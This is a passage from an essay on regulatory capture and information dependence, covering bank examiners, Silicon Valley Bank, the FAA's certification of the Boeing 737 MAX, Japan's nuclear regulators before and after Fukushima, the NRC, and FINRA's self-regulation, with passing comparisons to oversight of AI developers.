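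### Moving examiners out of the building

In the mid-2010s, after the financial crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, moved some of its resident examiners out of the largest banks and into its own offices. One aim was for the examiners to identify less with the people they were examining. They no longer worked in the same buildings as the banks' managers, though they still oversaw the same banks and met with the same managers.

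The case against such a move is that examiners working inside a bank learn things that never appear in a report. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) describes a study of banks whose regulator had closed a nearby field office. The banks came to rely more on borrowed money, especially where the closure had lengthened the drive between bank and regulator. The study concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweigh its drawbacks. The OCC's compromise may keep most of the examiners' knowledge, since a short walk across Manhattan is unlikely to do the same damage as a long drive. A regulator could test this by moving the teams at some banks a few years before others, then comparing their ratings with the banks' later losses. The New York Fed relies mainly on rotation and tries to reassign examiners every few years.

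### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had seen many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed. In November 2021 they issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals, and by the time it failed it had 31 findings outstanding, about three times as many as similar banks. But they rated the bank satisfactory until the summer of 2022, and they were still preparing to lower its rating for interest-rate risk when it collapsed. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded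 in an April 2023 review that the supervisors had failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

The supervisors criticised the bank repeatedly but lacked the will or the authority to insist on changes. Capture by familiarity is an unlikely explanation. A new team had taken over the bank's supervision in 2021 because of the bank's growth, and that team issued the six findings. Officials who had grown too close to the bank would probably not have criticised it so often. The bank's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Reserve Bank's board until the day of the failure, but such directors have no part in supervision.

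Barr's review attributed much of the delay to policy from Washington. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically faced the stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve Board relaxed its rules for such banks. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it. Barr favoured stricter regulation and had a motive to blame the previous leadership. But if the staff's account is accurate, policy from above explains the delay better than contact does. A change of policy would slow down new examiners as well as the long-serving ones whom contact should have made lenient towards their own banks.

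Capture could still have occurred higher up. In 2015 the bank's chief executive urged the Senate to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that banks like his presented little risk. The industry acted deliberately and policy changed the way he wanted, but it is much harder to show that he and other bankers caused an appreciable part of the change. Members of both parties voted for the 2018 law, and many of them sincerely wanted to help smaller banks. Moving or rotating examiners would not have changed any of this.

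### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the agencies have again limited what examiners may object to. In March 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop considering the risk to a bank's reputation, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In October the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed to reserve formal criticism mainly for violations of law and practices that could cause material financial harm. In November the Federal Reserve published principles for examiners, telling them to concentrate on material financial risks rather than procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. In January 2026 the OCC dropped its fixed examination requirements for small banks, except those set by statute.

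Supporters of the new approach also cite Silicon Valley Bank. They argue that its examiners spent too much time on governance and procedures, and too little on how rising interest rates were cutting the value of its bonds. The argument has some merit, since the bank failed despite 31 findings. A published standard also leaves less to private negotiation. But examiners who must show material harm before they object will tend to object later, and Barr's review criticised supervisors for waiting for more evidence. The new limits would also have weakened both of the New York team's objections to Goldman, because Silva's complaint about the Santander deal was largely about reputation and Segarra's was about a missing policy.

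Appointed officials announced these changes openly after an election, as is normal when policy is set from above. Banks had long asked for many of the changes, but that alone does not make them a case of capture. A better test will be whether examiners working under the new limits identify dangerous concentrations of risk earlier than the San Francisco team did, and whether their superiors let them act.

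## The aviation regulator and Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, leaves much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees, whereas bank examiners remain government employees even when they work inside a bank. In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner that dates from 1967. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Most pilots did not know the software existed.

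In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy, but also regulatory capture at the FAA. The case is at least as good an example of information dependence, because the FAA relied on Boeing for most of what it knew about the software.

### How the FAA certifies an airliner

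A manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can fly. A firm that changes an existing model can apply to amend the old type certificate, as Boeing did for the MAX. Approval of a design has five main steps:

1. The FAA and the manufacturer settle which safety rules apply and what evidence will show that the design meets them.
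2. The FAA decides which checks its own engineers will make and which it will delegate to the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
4. An FAA engineer, or a company employee acting for the FAA, decides whether the evidence is good enough.
5. The FAA reviews the delegated work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate.

During the MAX's certification, Boeing employees called "authorised representatives" acted for the FAA. Boeing paid and managed them, but in this work they were supposed to put the FAA's interests first.

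The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. The aviation blog View from the Wing reports in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing at least 40,000. World of Aviation reported in 2021 that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees. An engineer who has spent years on one company's flight controls may also notice a problem that an official would miss.

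The more contentious change was to who chose these engineers and whom they answered to. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who dealt directly with its own specialists. In 2005 it created a programme, fully introduced by 2009, that gave authority to a unit within the company instead. Boeing now chose the representatives, and they reported to the unit's managers, who were also Boeing employees. A representative who doubted a design would therefore normally tell another Boeing employee first. In a 2011 report quoted by the House committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the programme had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who did its work.

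The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk work and keep anything new or critical. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks on the MAX (32%). By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The House committee took these figures from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020).

### MCAS inside Boeing and at the FAA

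The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

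Boeing had a large financial reason to present the software as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator for the MAX. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and an option on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million on this contract alone, or at least $391 million if Southwest bought all the optional aircraft.

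In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule required it to.

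In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. They wrote in their notes that presenting it as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no sign that the FAA learned the reason for it. In December 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

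Boeing made the most important change in March 2016, when it gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. It did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA.

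After a test flight that June, another representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues at Boeing, particularly test pilots, dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not inform the FAA.

Some of this may have been confusion rather than concealment. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign but told the committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. The notes from 2013 are harder to explain as confusion, because they record a reason for drawing less attention to the system.

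Within the FAA, the offices responsible for different parts of the approval also communicated poorly with one another. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, concludes that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also finds that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process was a poor safeguard because its guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old model.

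The FAA depended on Boeing both for data and for a sense of which systems needed scrutiny. It had to know that MCAS was important before it could ask the right questions, and Boeing's description gave it little reason to think so. More inspectors might not have helped much if they had reviewed the same description. Government AI safety institutes could face a similar problem because they rely on developers for access to unreleased models.

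### When an agency is worth capturing

An agency that knows more than the legislature can help a firm by withholding information. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) presents a model of capture based on this idea. In the model, a firm has either low or high costs, and Congress does not know which. The agency sometimes finds proof, and it can claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence.

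Suppose Congress needs a service that costs the firm either $80 million or $100 million to provide. Without proof of the firm's costs, Congress has to offer $100 million in case they are high, so a low-cost firm keeps $20 million in profit. If the agency proves that costs are low, Congress pays only $80 million. The agency's silence is therefore worth $20 million to a low-cost firm and nothing to a high-cost firm, which has no profit to protect.

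The firm can try to buy that silence, but favours are an inefficient way to pay. Bribes carry legal risks, and officials may value a dinner or a future job at less than it costs the firm. If each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $2, the firm can offer the agency at most $10 million of benefit. Congress can outbid it by rewarding disclosure with slightly more than $10 million. The total bill is then about $90 million instead of $100 million. In general, disclosure is safe when:

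(1 + λ)*r* ≥ *S*

*r* is the agency's extra reward for disclosure and *S* is what the firm gains from silence. λ is the extra cost to the firm of giving the agency a dollar's worth of favours. In the example, λ is 1 and *S* is $20 million, so *r* must be at least $10 million.

Congress can also reduce *S*. Suppose it still offers $100 million but takes back 40% of the difference if the firm's costs are lower. A low-cost firm then receives $92 million and keeps $12 million, so a reward of $6 million is enough to make the agency disclose. But the firm keeps only 60 cents of each dollar it saves, so it has less reason to cut costs.

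In the model, Congress accepts weaker incentives for efficiency to make capture less tempting, and nobody pays a bribe. The threat of capture therefore reduces efficiency even when investigators would find nothing improper. Laffont and Tirole also show that customers who want more output have no such power over the agency, because hiding information would only raise the price.

### How well the model fits the MAX

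The Southwest contract greatly increased what Boeing stood to gain if the FAA did not know how MCAS worked, which is the opposite of what the model recommends. Some evidence also suggests that the agency hid information from those above it. In a December 2020 staff report, the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee said FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. It also said Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

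Laffont and Tirole's model fits the original approval of MCAS badly. They assume the agency may have proof and ask whether it will pass the proof on. But Boeing had the evidence about MCAS, and rewarding the FAA for disclosure would have achieved nothing if the FAA had nothing to disclose. The model also treats the agency's chance of finding the truth as fixed, for instance by its budget. Boeing could reduce that chance by describing a new system as part of an old one.

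The model fits better if the authorised representatives take the agency's place and the FAA takes that of Congress. Several representatives had evidence that the FAA lacked. Boeing controlled their pay and careers, so it could reward or punish them at little cost, which makes λ close to zero. In the numerical example, that would raise the reward needed for disclosure from $10 million to $20 million. Representatives had little to gain, and possibly much to lose, by telling the FAA more than the rules required.

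In Boeing's November 2016 survey of its representatives, 39% of those who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The survey does not show how severe the pressure was or whether it changed a decision on MCAS. Some representatives raised concerns within the company, but the model would predict that people working in these conditions would not raise them with the FAA.

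*A Theory of Soft Capture* models a form of capture that requires no favours or threats. The regulator saves the cost of investigating by passing on the firm's information, and the firm protects its advantage by supplying less precise information. This benefits both but not the public. The FAA came to accept Boeing's account of MCAS in a similar way, although Boeing's notes from 2013 suggest a more deliberate choice.

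### Capture, shortage or deception?

Boeing's secrecy is some evidence against capture. A firm has little need to disguise a system from a regulator that will approve it anyway. The staff who wrote the 2013 notes evidently expected the FAA to demand more testing and training if it saw MCAS as new. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set the training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud. Still, Boeing's deception explains the approval of MCAS better than FAA leniency does.

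Congress was partly responsible for the amount of delegation. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry to improve certification, and the FAA set up a committee with one chair from its staff and one from Boeing. The committee's recommendations led the FAA to expand and improve the delegation programme. Agency managers also wanted faster and more predictable approvals. Obeying Congress was not capture, unless manufacturers had persuaded Congress to act against the public interest. Supporters of delegation could also cite an excellent safety record, with only one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018.

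Another plausible reason for delegation is that the regulator was short of staff. If that was the main reason, it should have delegated extensively to other manufacturers too, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. This makes special treatment of Boeing a less likely explanation, but does not rule out influence by the industry as a whole.

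The House committee reported that FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another airliner, the 787. Neither a shortage of staff nor deception explains these decisions, because the specialists had already found the problems. Managers can have good reasons to overrule engineers, so two disputes do not prove a pattern. But in a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety. The survey followed the two MAX crashes, which may have made staff more critical.

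The FAA was also lenient about violations it knew of. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. An authorised representative agreed to leave the repair until 2020, and Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault before the first crash. The safety rules did not require the alert, but Boeing had included it in the approved design, so it had to make the alert work. By September 2020 the FAA had still not penalised the company.

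An earlier settlement, which took effect in 2016, was also weakly enforced. It resolved 13 investigations into Boeing and required the company to pay $12 million, plus up to $24 million more if it failed to meet its obligations. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of them, but the FAA had not sought the extra money. The strongest evidence for capture therefore concerns enforcement. The committee's evidence on MCAS mainly shows that the FAA knew too little and had given up too many chances to learn more.

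### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose much of what Boeing had kept to itself. They must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it might fail. Before the FAA delegates checks on a critical new feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The ten-second simulator test would have been central to such a review.

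The law also gave the FAA back its say in who represents it. The agency must approve new representatives at makers of large aircraft and assign them FAA advisers, and company managers face penalties for interfering with the representatives' work. This restores some of the direct contact the FAA had with its representatives before 2009, although the companies still pay them.

Congress later relaxed one requirement of the 2020 law, which barred the FAA from certifying more airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. The FAA had let Boeing omit such a system from the MAX after Boeing argued that it would be impractical and expensive. Two more versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features. The exemption had a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because pilots who fly several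 versions of an aircraft may benefit if the cockpits match.

The FAA still enforced the new rules unevenly. In 2024 the inspector general found that the agency had not made Boeing provide enough detail about allegations of undue pressure, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). Without that detail, the FAA could not easily tell whether the Boeing employees who acted as its representatives were free to disagree with the company.

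### The door plug and the return of authority

In January 2024 a badly fitted panel, known as a door plug, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX over Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely. The fault was in production, not design, and the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month.

Delegation of the final check cannot explain this failure, because the FAA's own inspectors had been certifying every new MAX since 2019, when the agency stopped Boeing from issuing the airworthiness certificates. The FAA did the same for the 787 in 2022. By the final inspection, workers have closed up much of the aircraft, and an independent inspector may be no better than the manufacturer's at finding what is hidden inside.

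The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA did not use data to choose which parts of Boeing's production to audit, that its system could not identify repeated violations, and that it had no criteria for returning authority to Boeing. In August 2023, before the door-plug accident, FAA officials had tried to restore some of that authority, although inspection problems on the 737 were increasing. For the 787, they had relied on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing.

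The FAA was more cautious the next time it returned authority to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years, but kept control of the final certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reported that production quality was comparable in both sets of weeks over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all of them.

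The FAA kept the power to approve new designs. It has since certified the 737 MAX-10 itself, according to CAPA's *Federal Aviation Administration Issues Certification for Boeing 737 MAX-10*. It also continues to audit production and says its inspectors can now spend more time on the assembly line, where they have a better chance of finding a fault before workers cover it.

Having Boeing and the FAA do the final check in alternating weeks was a sensible trial that provided much better evidence than three inspections. The results suggest that Boeing's inspectors were not noticeably more lenient than the government's at that stage. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and may have been more careful than it will be later. Similar findings could also mean that both groups missed the same hidden faults. The FAA could test this by comparing the defects that airlines later find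 in aircraft from Boeing's weeks and from its own.

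## Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the relationship between the country's nuclear regulators and the power companies was one of "regulatory capture".

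### Promotion and safety in one ministry

The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines. It too had started inside an agency set up to promote the industry, according to *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018).

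METI often moved officials back and forth between its oversight and promotion divisions, according to a press report republished by Transcend. An official who ordered an expensive repair might therefore spend the next few years working with people whose plans the repair had disrupted.

Senior officials could also retire into well-paid jobs at companies they had overseen, a custom known as amakudari ("descent from heaven"). The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex-bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011) reports that METI investigated the practice after the accident and found that 68 of its former elite officials had taken top posts at 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years, and that 13 still held such posts. Five had gone to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi. Toru Ishida, a former head of METI's energy agency, became a senior adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, months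 after leaving the ministry, according to The Japan Times' *METI hit for amakudari habits that put retirees in Tepco* (2011).

The figures show that the jobs existed, but not that the hope of getting one changed any decision. Testing that would require a comparison like the one in the patent study. Ishida also came from the side of METI that promoted energy, so his case is better evidence about the ministry than about its safety inspectors.

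### The parliamentary commission

Parliament created the commission in the autumn of 2011, after the cabinet had started its own inquiry. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), then in opposition, had governed Japan for most of the previous half-century. It feared that the cabinet's inquiry would blame past LDP governments, according to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the four main investigations. The LDP and its allies pushed through a law for a separate inquiry.

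The commission had ten members, none of them politicians, and its chairman was Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. It could ask parliament to use its investigative powers to obtain evidence. In about six months it interviewed 1,167 people for a total of more than 900 hours, made over 2,000 document requests and broadcast its meetings online. A Japanese digest of its report, *ダイジェスト版* (2012), sets out its main findings.

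In 1993, the Nuclear Safety Commission concluded that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all alternating-current power. It reasoned that such a loss was unlikely and the reactors could cope well enough. The parliamentary commission found that the regulator had asked the operators to write this justification.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American regulator required plants to keep equipment for a total loss of power and to train staff to use it. NISA learned of the requirement but did not tell the Japanese operators. The commission thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had passed on the necessary parts of the requirement and insisted on similar measures.

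In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guideline, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against it. TEPCO promised a final report by June 2009, then decided internally to postpone it until January 2016. NISA and TEPCO both knew that Fukushima Daiichi needed reinforcing to meet the guideline, but TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three reactors that later melted down. NISA treated the checks as voluntary and accepted the delay.

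By 2006, NISA and TEPCO both understood that a tsunami higher than the plant's grounds would cut off all power. They also knew that a lower one could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores if it exceeded the height a civil engineering society had estimated. NISA knew that TEPCO was putting off its response, but gave it no clear instruction to act.

The commission found that TEPCO, through the industry's federation, pressed regulators to delay or soften new rules. The company was concerned that the rules might keep its existing reactors out of service, and that they would contradict its past safety claims, which could hurt it in lawsuits. The regulators knew less than the company, had their own past approvals to defend in court and, in NISA's case, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission concluded that regulator and regulated had ended up in a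 "reversed relationship" (*gyakuten kankei*), and that nuclear safety supervision had collapsed as a result.

### Does the evidence show capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture first requires a standard of good policy that evidence could prove wrong. In Japan, the regulators had written that standard themselves in the 2006 guideline. NISA and TEPCO both accepted before the accident that the reactors fell short of it, so the finding does not depend on hindsight.

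The case also meets the second requirement, a shift away from the public interest, because NISA left the guideline in place but did not make TEPCO follow it. This was corrosive capture, and it was hard for outsiders to notice because the published rules had become stricter.

The third requirement is deliberate and effective action by the industry. The commission documented TEPCO's motive and lobbying, which is good evidence of intent. The effect of the lobbying is harder to judge, because NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission had their own reasons to avoid admitting that approved reactors were unsafe. But the test only requires that the industry caused an appreciable part of the shift, and writing the regulator's reasons on its behalf is one of the most direct forms of influence. The Japanese case probably meets the strict definition better than those of the railways, the banks or Boeing.

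This does not mean the capture was strong in Moss and Carpenter's sense. The accident was enormously costly, but TEPCO would probably not have built better defences without a regulator. The argument for replacing the regulators was stronger than the argument for having none, and Japan did replace them.

### Other explanations

The cabinet's inquiry put more weight on ordinary failings. According to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), engineers had an established method for estimating the probability of accidents caused by earthquakes, but not by tsunamis and other external events. Checking plants against the 2006 guideline left little time to introduce better methods. NISA had too few staff to keep up with practice abroad, and both officials and operators believed in a "myth of safety" that a severe accident could not happen in Japan.

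A shortage of staff and methods explains why nobody had studied every natural hazard, but it does little to explain why NISA failed to act on a danger it had already identified. Holding TEPCO to its own deadline would have taken few people.

The safety myth is a more serious alternative explanation to capture, since a regulator that believed the myth would have been mistaken rather than captured. Toru Ogino, then head of the secretariat of the agency that replaced NISA, distinguished the two explanations in a paper of personal comments and noted that the wider society had shared the myth. But NISA and TEPCO had known since at least 2006 how a tsunami could disable the plant. TEPCO's worry about lawsuits also suggests that it was defending a claim it knew to be vulnerable.

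The commission traced the problem partly to nearly fifty years of one-party rule. That finding reflected badly on the LDP, so political bias seems less likely, even though the party helped create the commission. *Lessons From Fukushima* reports that the other investigations also found weak oversight, although TEPCO's own inquiry disagreed on some points. Only the parliamentary commission argued that the earthquake might have seriously damaged one reactor before the tsunami arrived.

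The report's most disputed explanation was cultural. The Japanese digest blamed specific arrangements, such as lifetime employment and promotion by seniority, and a mindset that took them for granted. In the English edition, Kurokawa went further and blamed habits of Japanese culture such as deference to authority. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* described this part of the message as curiously abstract. Kurokawa and Ninomiya later defended it, arguing that new laws would achieve little unless people in Japanese organisations felt obliged to dissent.

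Dissent probably would have helped, but reluctance to dissent is not especially Japanese. Examiners at the New York Fed were also afraid to contradict their bosses, and Boeing's engineers kept their doubts inside the company. TEPCO's fear of idle reactors and lost lawsuits can explain why it lobbied against particular rules, which national culture cannot, and a power company anywhere might have the same fear.

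### The replacement regulator

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), attached to the Ministry of the Environment instead of METI. New rules in 2013 required old reactors to meet current standards, which NISA had never had the legal power to demand. The parliamentary commission had asked for a "no-return rule" that would bar staff, without exception, from going back to the ministries they came from. The law that created the NRA barred transfers to bodies that promote nuclear power, but allowed exceptions in the first five years.

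Kurokawa and Ninomiya called the changes cosmetic. They complained that parliament had done little to monitor the new agency, and cited a 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose leader said that inspectors needed freedom to go anywhere in a plant at any time. Kurokawa was judging how well others had carried out his recommendations, so he was likely to be somewhat disappointed, and the NRA's later decisions are better evidence of how much had changed.

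In November 2024 the Nuclear Regulation Authority, NISA's successor, refused for the first time to let a reactor restart under the new rules, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath Tsuruga 2. NISA seems unlikely to have done the same, given its willingness to wait for TEPCO.

The Hamaoka plant was a harder test for the NRA. It stands in an area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake, and its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of its reactors. The company's estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might face was based on manipulated data. The NRA broadly approved that estimate in September 2023 and approved the tsunami estimate in October 2024, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

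Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to their average. Outside lawyers found that its employees had chosen the wave they wanted and then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Suppose that honest simulations would average 1,000 units of shaking, but the company prefers a wave of 800. It can run the model many times, keep 19 other waves that average about 800 and discard the rest. The regulator then sees a typical wave in a set of 20 and cannot tell from the set how many the company discarded.

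A whistleblower alerted the NRA in February 2025. The agency ran its own investigation and suspended its review of the plant that December, according to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. In January 2026 its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, publicly called the data "a fabrication", as Jiji Press reported in *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*.

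NISA had treated an earlier whistleblower very differently. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected equipment at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, reported that TEPCO was hiding a cracked part. NISA gave TEPCO his name and told it to inspect its own reactors, according to the report republished by Transcend. The contrast is good evidence that the NRA is more independent than its predecessor.

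The lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect earthquake assessments involved misconduct such as false explanations and concealment. Employees had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. Japanese media reported on 1 December that the NRA's secretariat had put the breach in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely by year's end (Zhang, 2026, Xinhua, in Chinese).

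As with Boeing, the deception is evidence against capture. But the NRA still depended on Chubu for the simulations, and its separation from METI did not change that. The NRA could reduce the problem by requiring companies to submit every simulation run, or by choosing the settings and running a sample itself.

### Resident inspectors in the United States

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation much earlier. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for safety, as AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes. The NRC usually keeps two resident inspectors at each plant and sends other inspectors during the year.

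The NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant to protect their objectivity. The limit may stop friendships from becoming too strong, but it is probably too long to prevent habit, given that Florida's restaurant inspectors reported fewer violations by their second visit. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, Nilsen (2026) reports that one NRC employee said inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. This is some evidence that the inspections are useful, though the employee has an interest in defending them.

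In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. In the best-known review of leniency at the NRC, the agency's inspector general found that officials had let the plant postpone an inspection, largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. Officials at headquarters made that decision, so moving resident inspectors more often would not have prevented it.

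### Pressure on the American commission

In 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order's aim as refocusing the NRC on encouraging new nuclear power. In September 2026 the agency proposed an overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight rules. The chairman, Ho Nieh, says the NRC remains independent and will not rubber-stamp applications. But he has also defined success as "shovels in the ground", meaning the start of construction on projects the agency has licensed, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

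The NRC is losing experienced people as its workload grows. A commissioner told the Senate in May 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The White House has proposed cutting the agency's budget by 8.1% and its inspector general's by 24.2%. The second cut would weaken the inspector general's office, which investigated Davis-Besse.

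Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the political pressure on the agency with the collusion that preceded Fukushima. The comparison is only partly fair, because the president gave his order openly and Congress had already passed a law telling the NRC to become more efficient. Slow licensing also harms the public, so faster approval is not in itself evidence of capture. But a regulator that measures its success by how much gets built is resuming part of the promotional role that Congress removed in 1974.

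A March 2026 proposal would cut the NRC's total inspection hours by 40%, but officials told Nilsen that it would not affect resident inspectors. In that case, the whole reduction would fall on visiting inspectors. If residents now provide 50 of every 100 inspection hours, they would provide 50 of the remaining 60. The residents know a plant best, but there would be far fewer outsiders to notice what they had missed.

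## Financial self-regulation and auditors paid by those they audit

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does most of the day-to-day policing of American stockbrokers. It is a private self-regulatory organisation funded by the brokers, and some people want to copy it for AI developers. A regulator that depends on its members' money may go easy on them. Private auditors may do the same, because the firms they check usually choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from auditors, since researchers have been able to change who pays them and measure the effects.

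### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It examines firms, monitors trading for signs of manipulation, and can fine, suspend or expel members. It receives no taxpayer money. About 60% of its $1.66 billion operating revenue in 2025 came from regulatory fees, many of which rise with a firm's income or trading. Another 23% came from charges for particular services, such as qualification exams, and 17% from contract work, mostly for other regulators.

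Representatives of the industry and the public both sit on FINRA's board, which approves its budget. Member firms also have seats on advisory committees, and people from the industry can help judge some disciplinary cases. Only the board's public representatives sit on the committee that oversees executive pay.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file new rules and fees with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can change any FINRA rule. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also examines FINRA's budget, governance and pay, and Congress's audit office checks how well the SEC does this.

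### Expertise, money and speed

Supporters of self-regulation argue that people who work in a market understand it best. FINRA consults its members about new rules and can pay enough to recruit from Wall Street. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, has a salary of $1.1 million and received another $2.51 million in incentive pay in 2026, far more than a government agency could offer.

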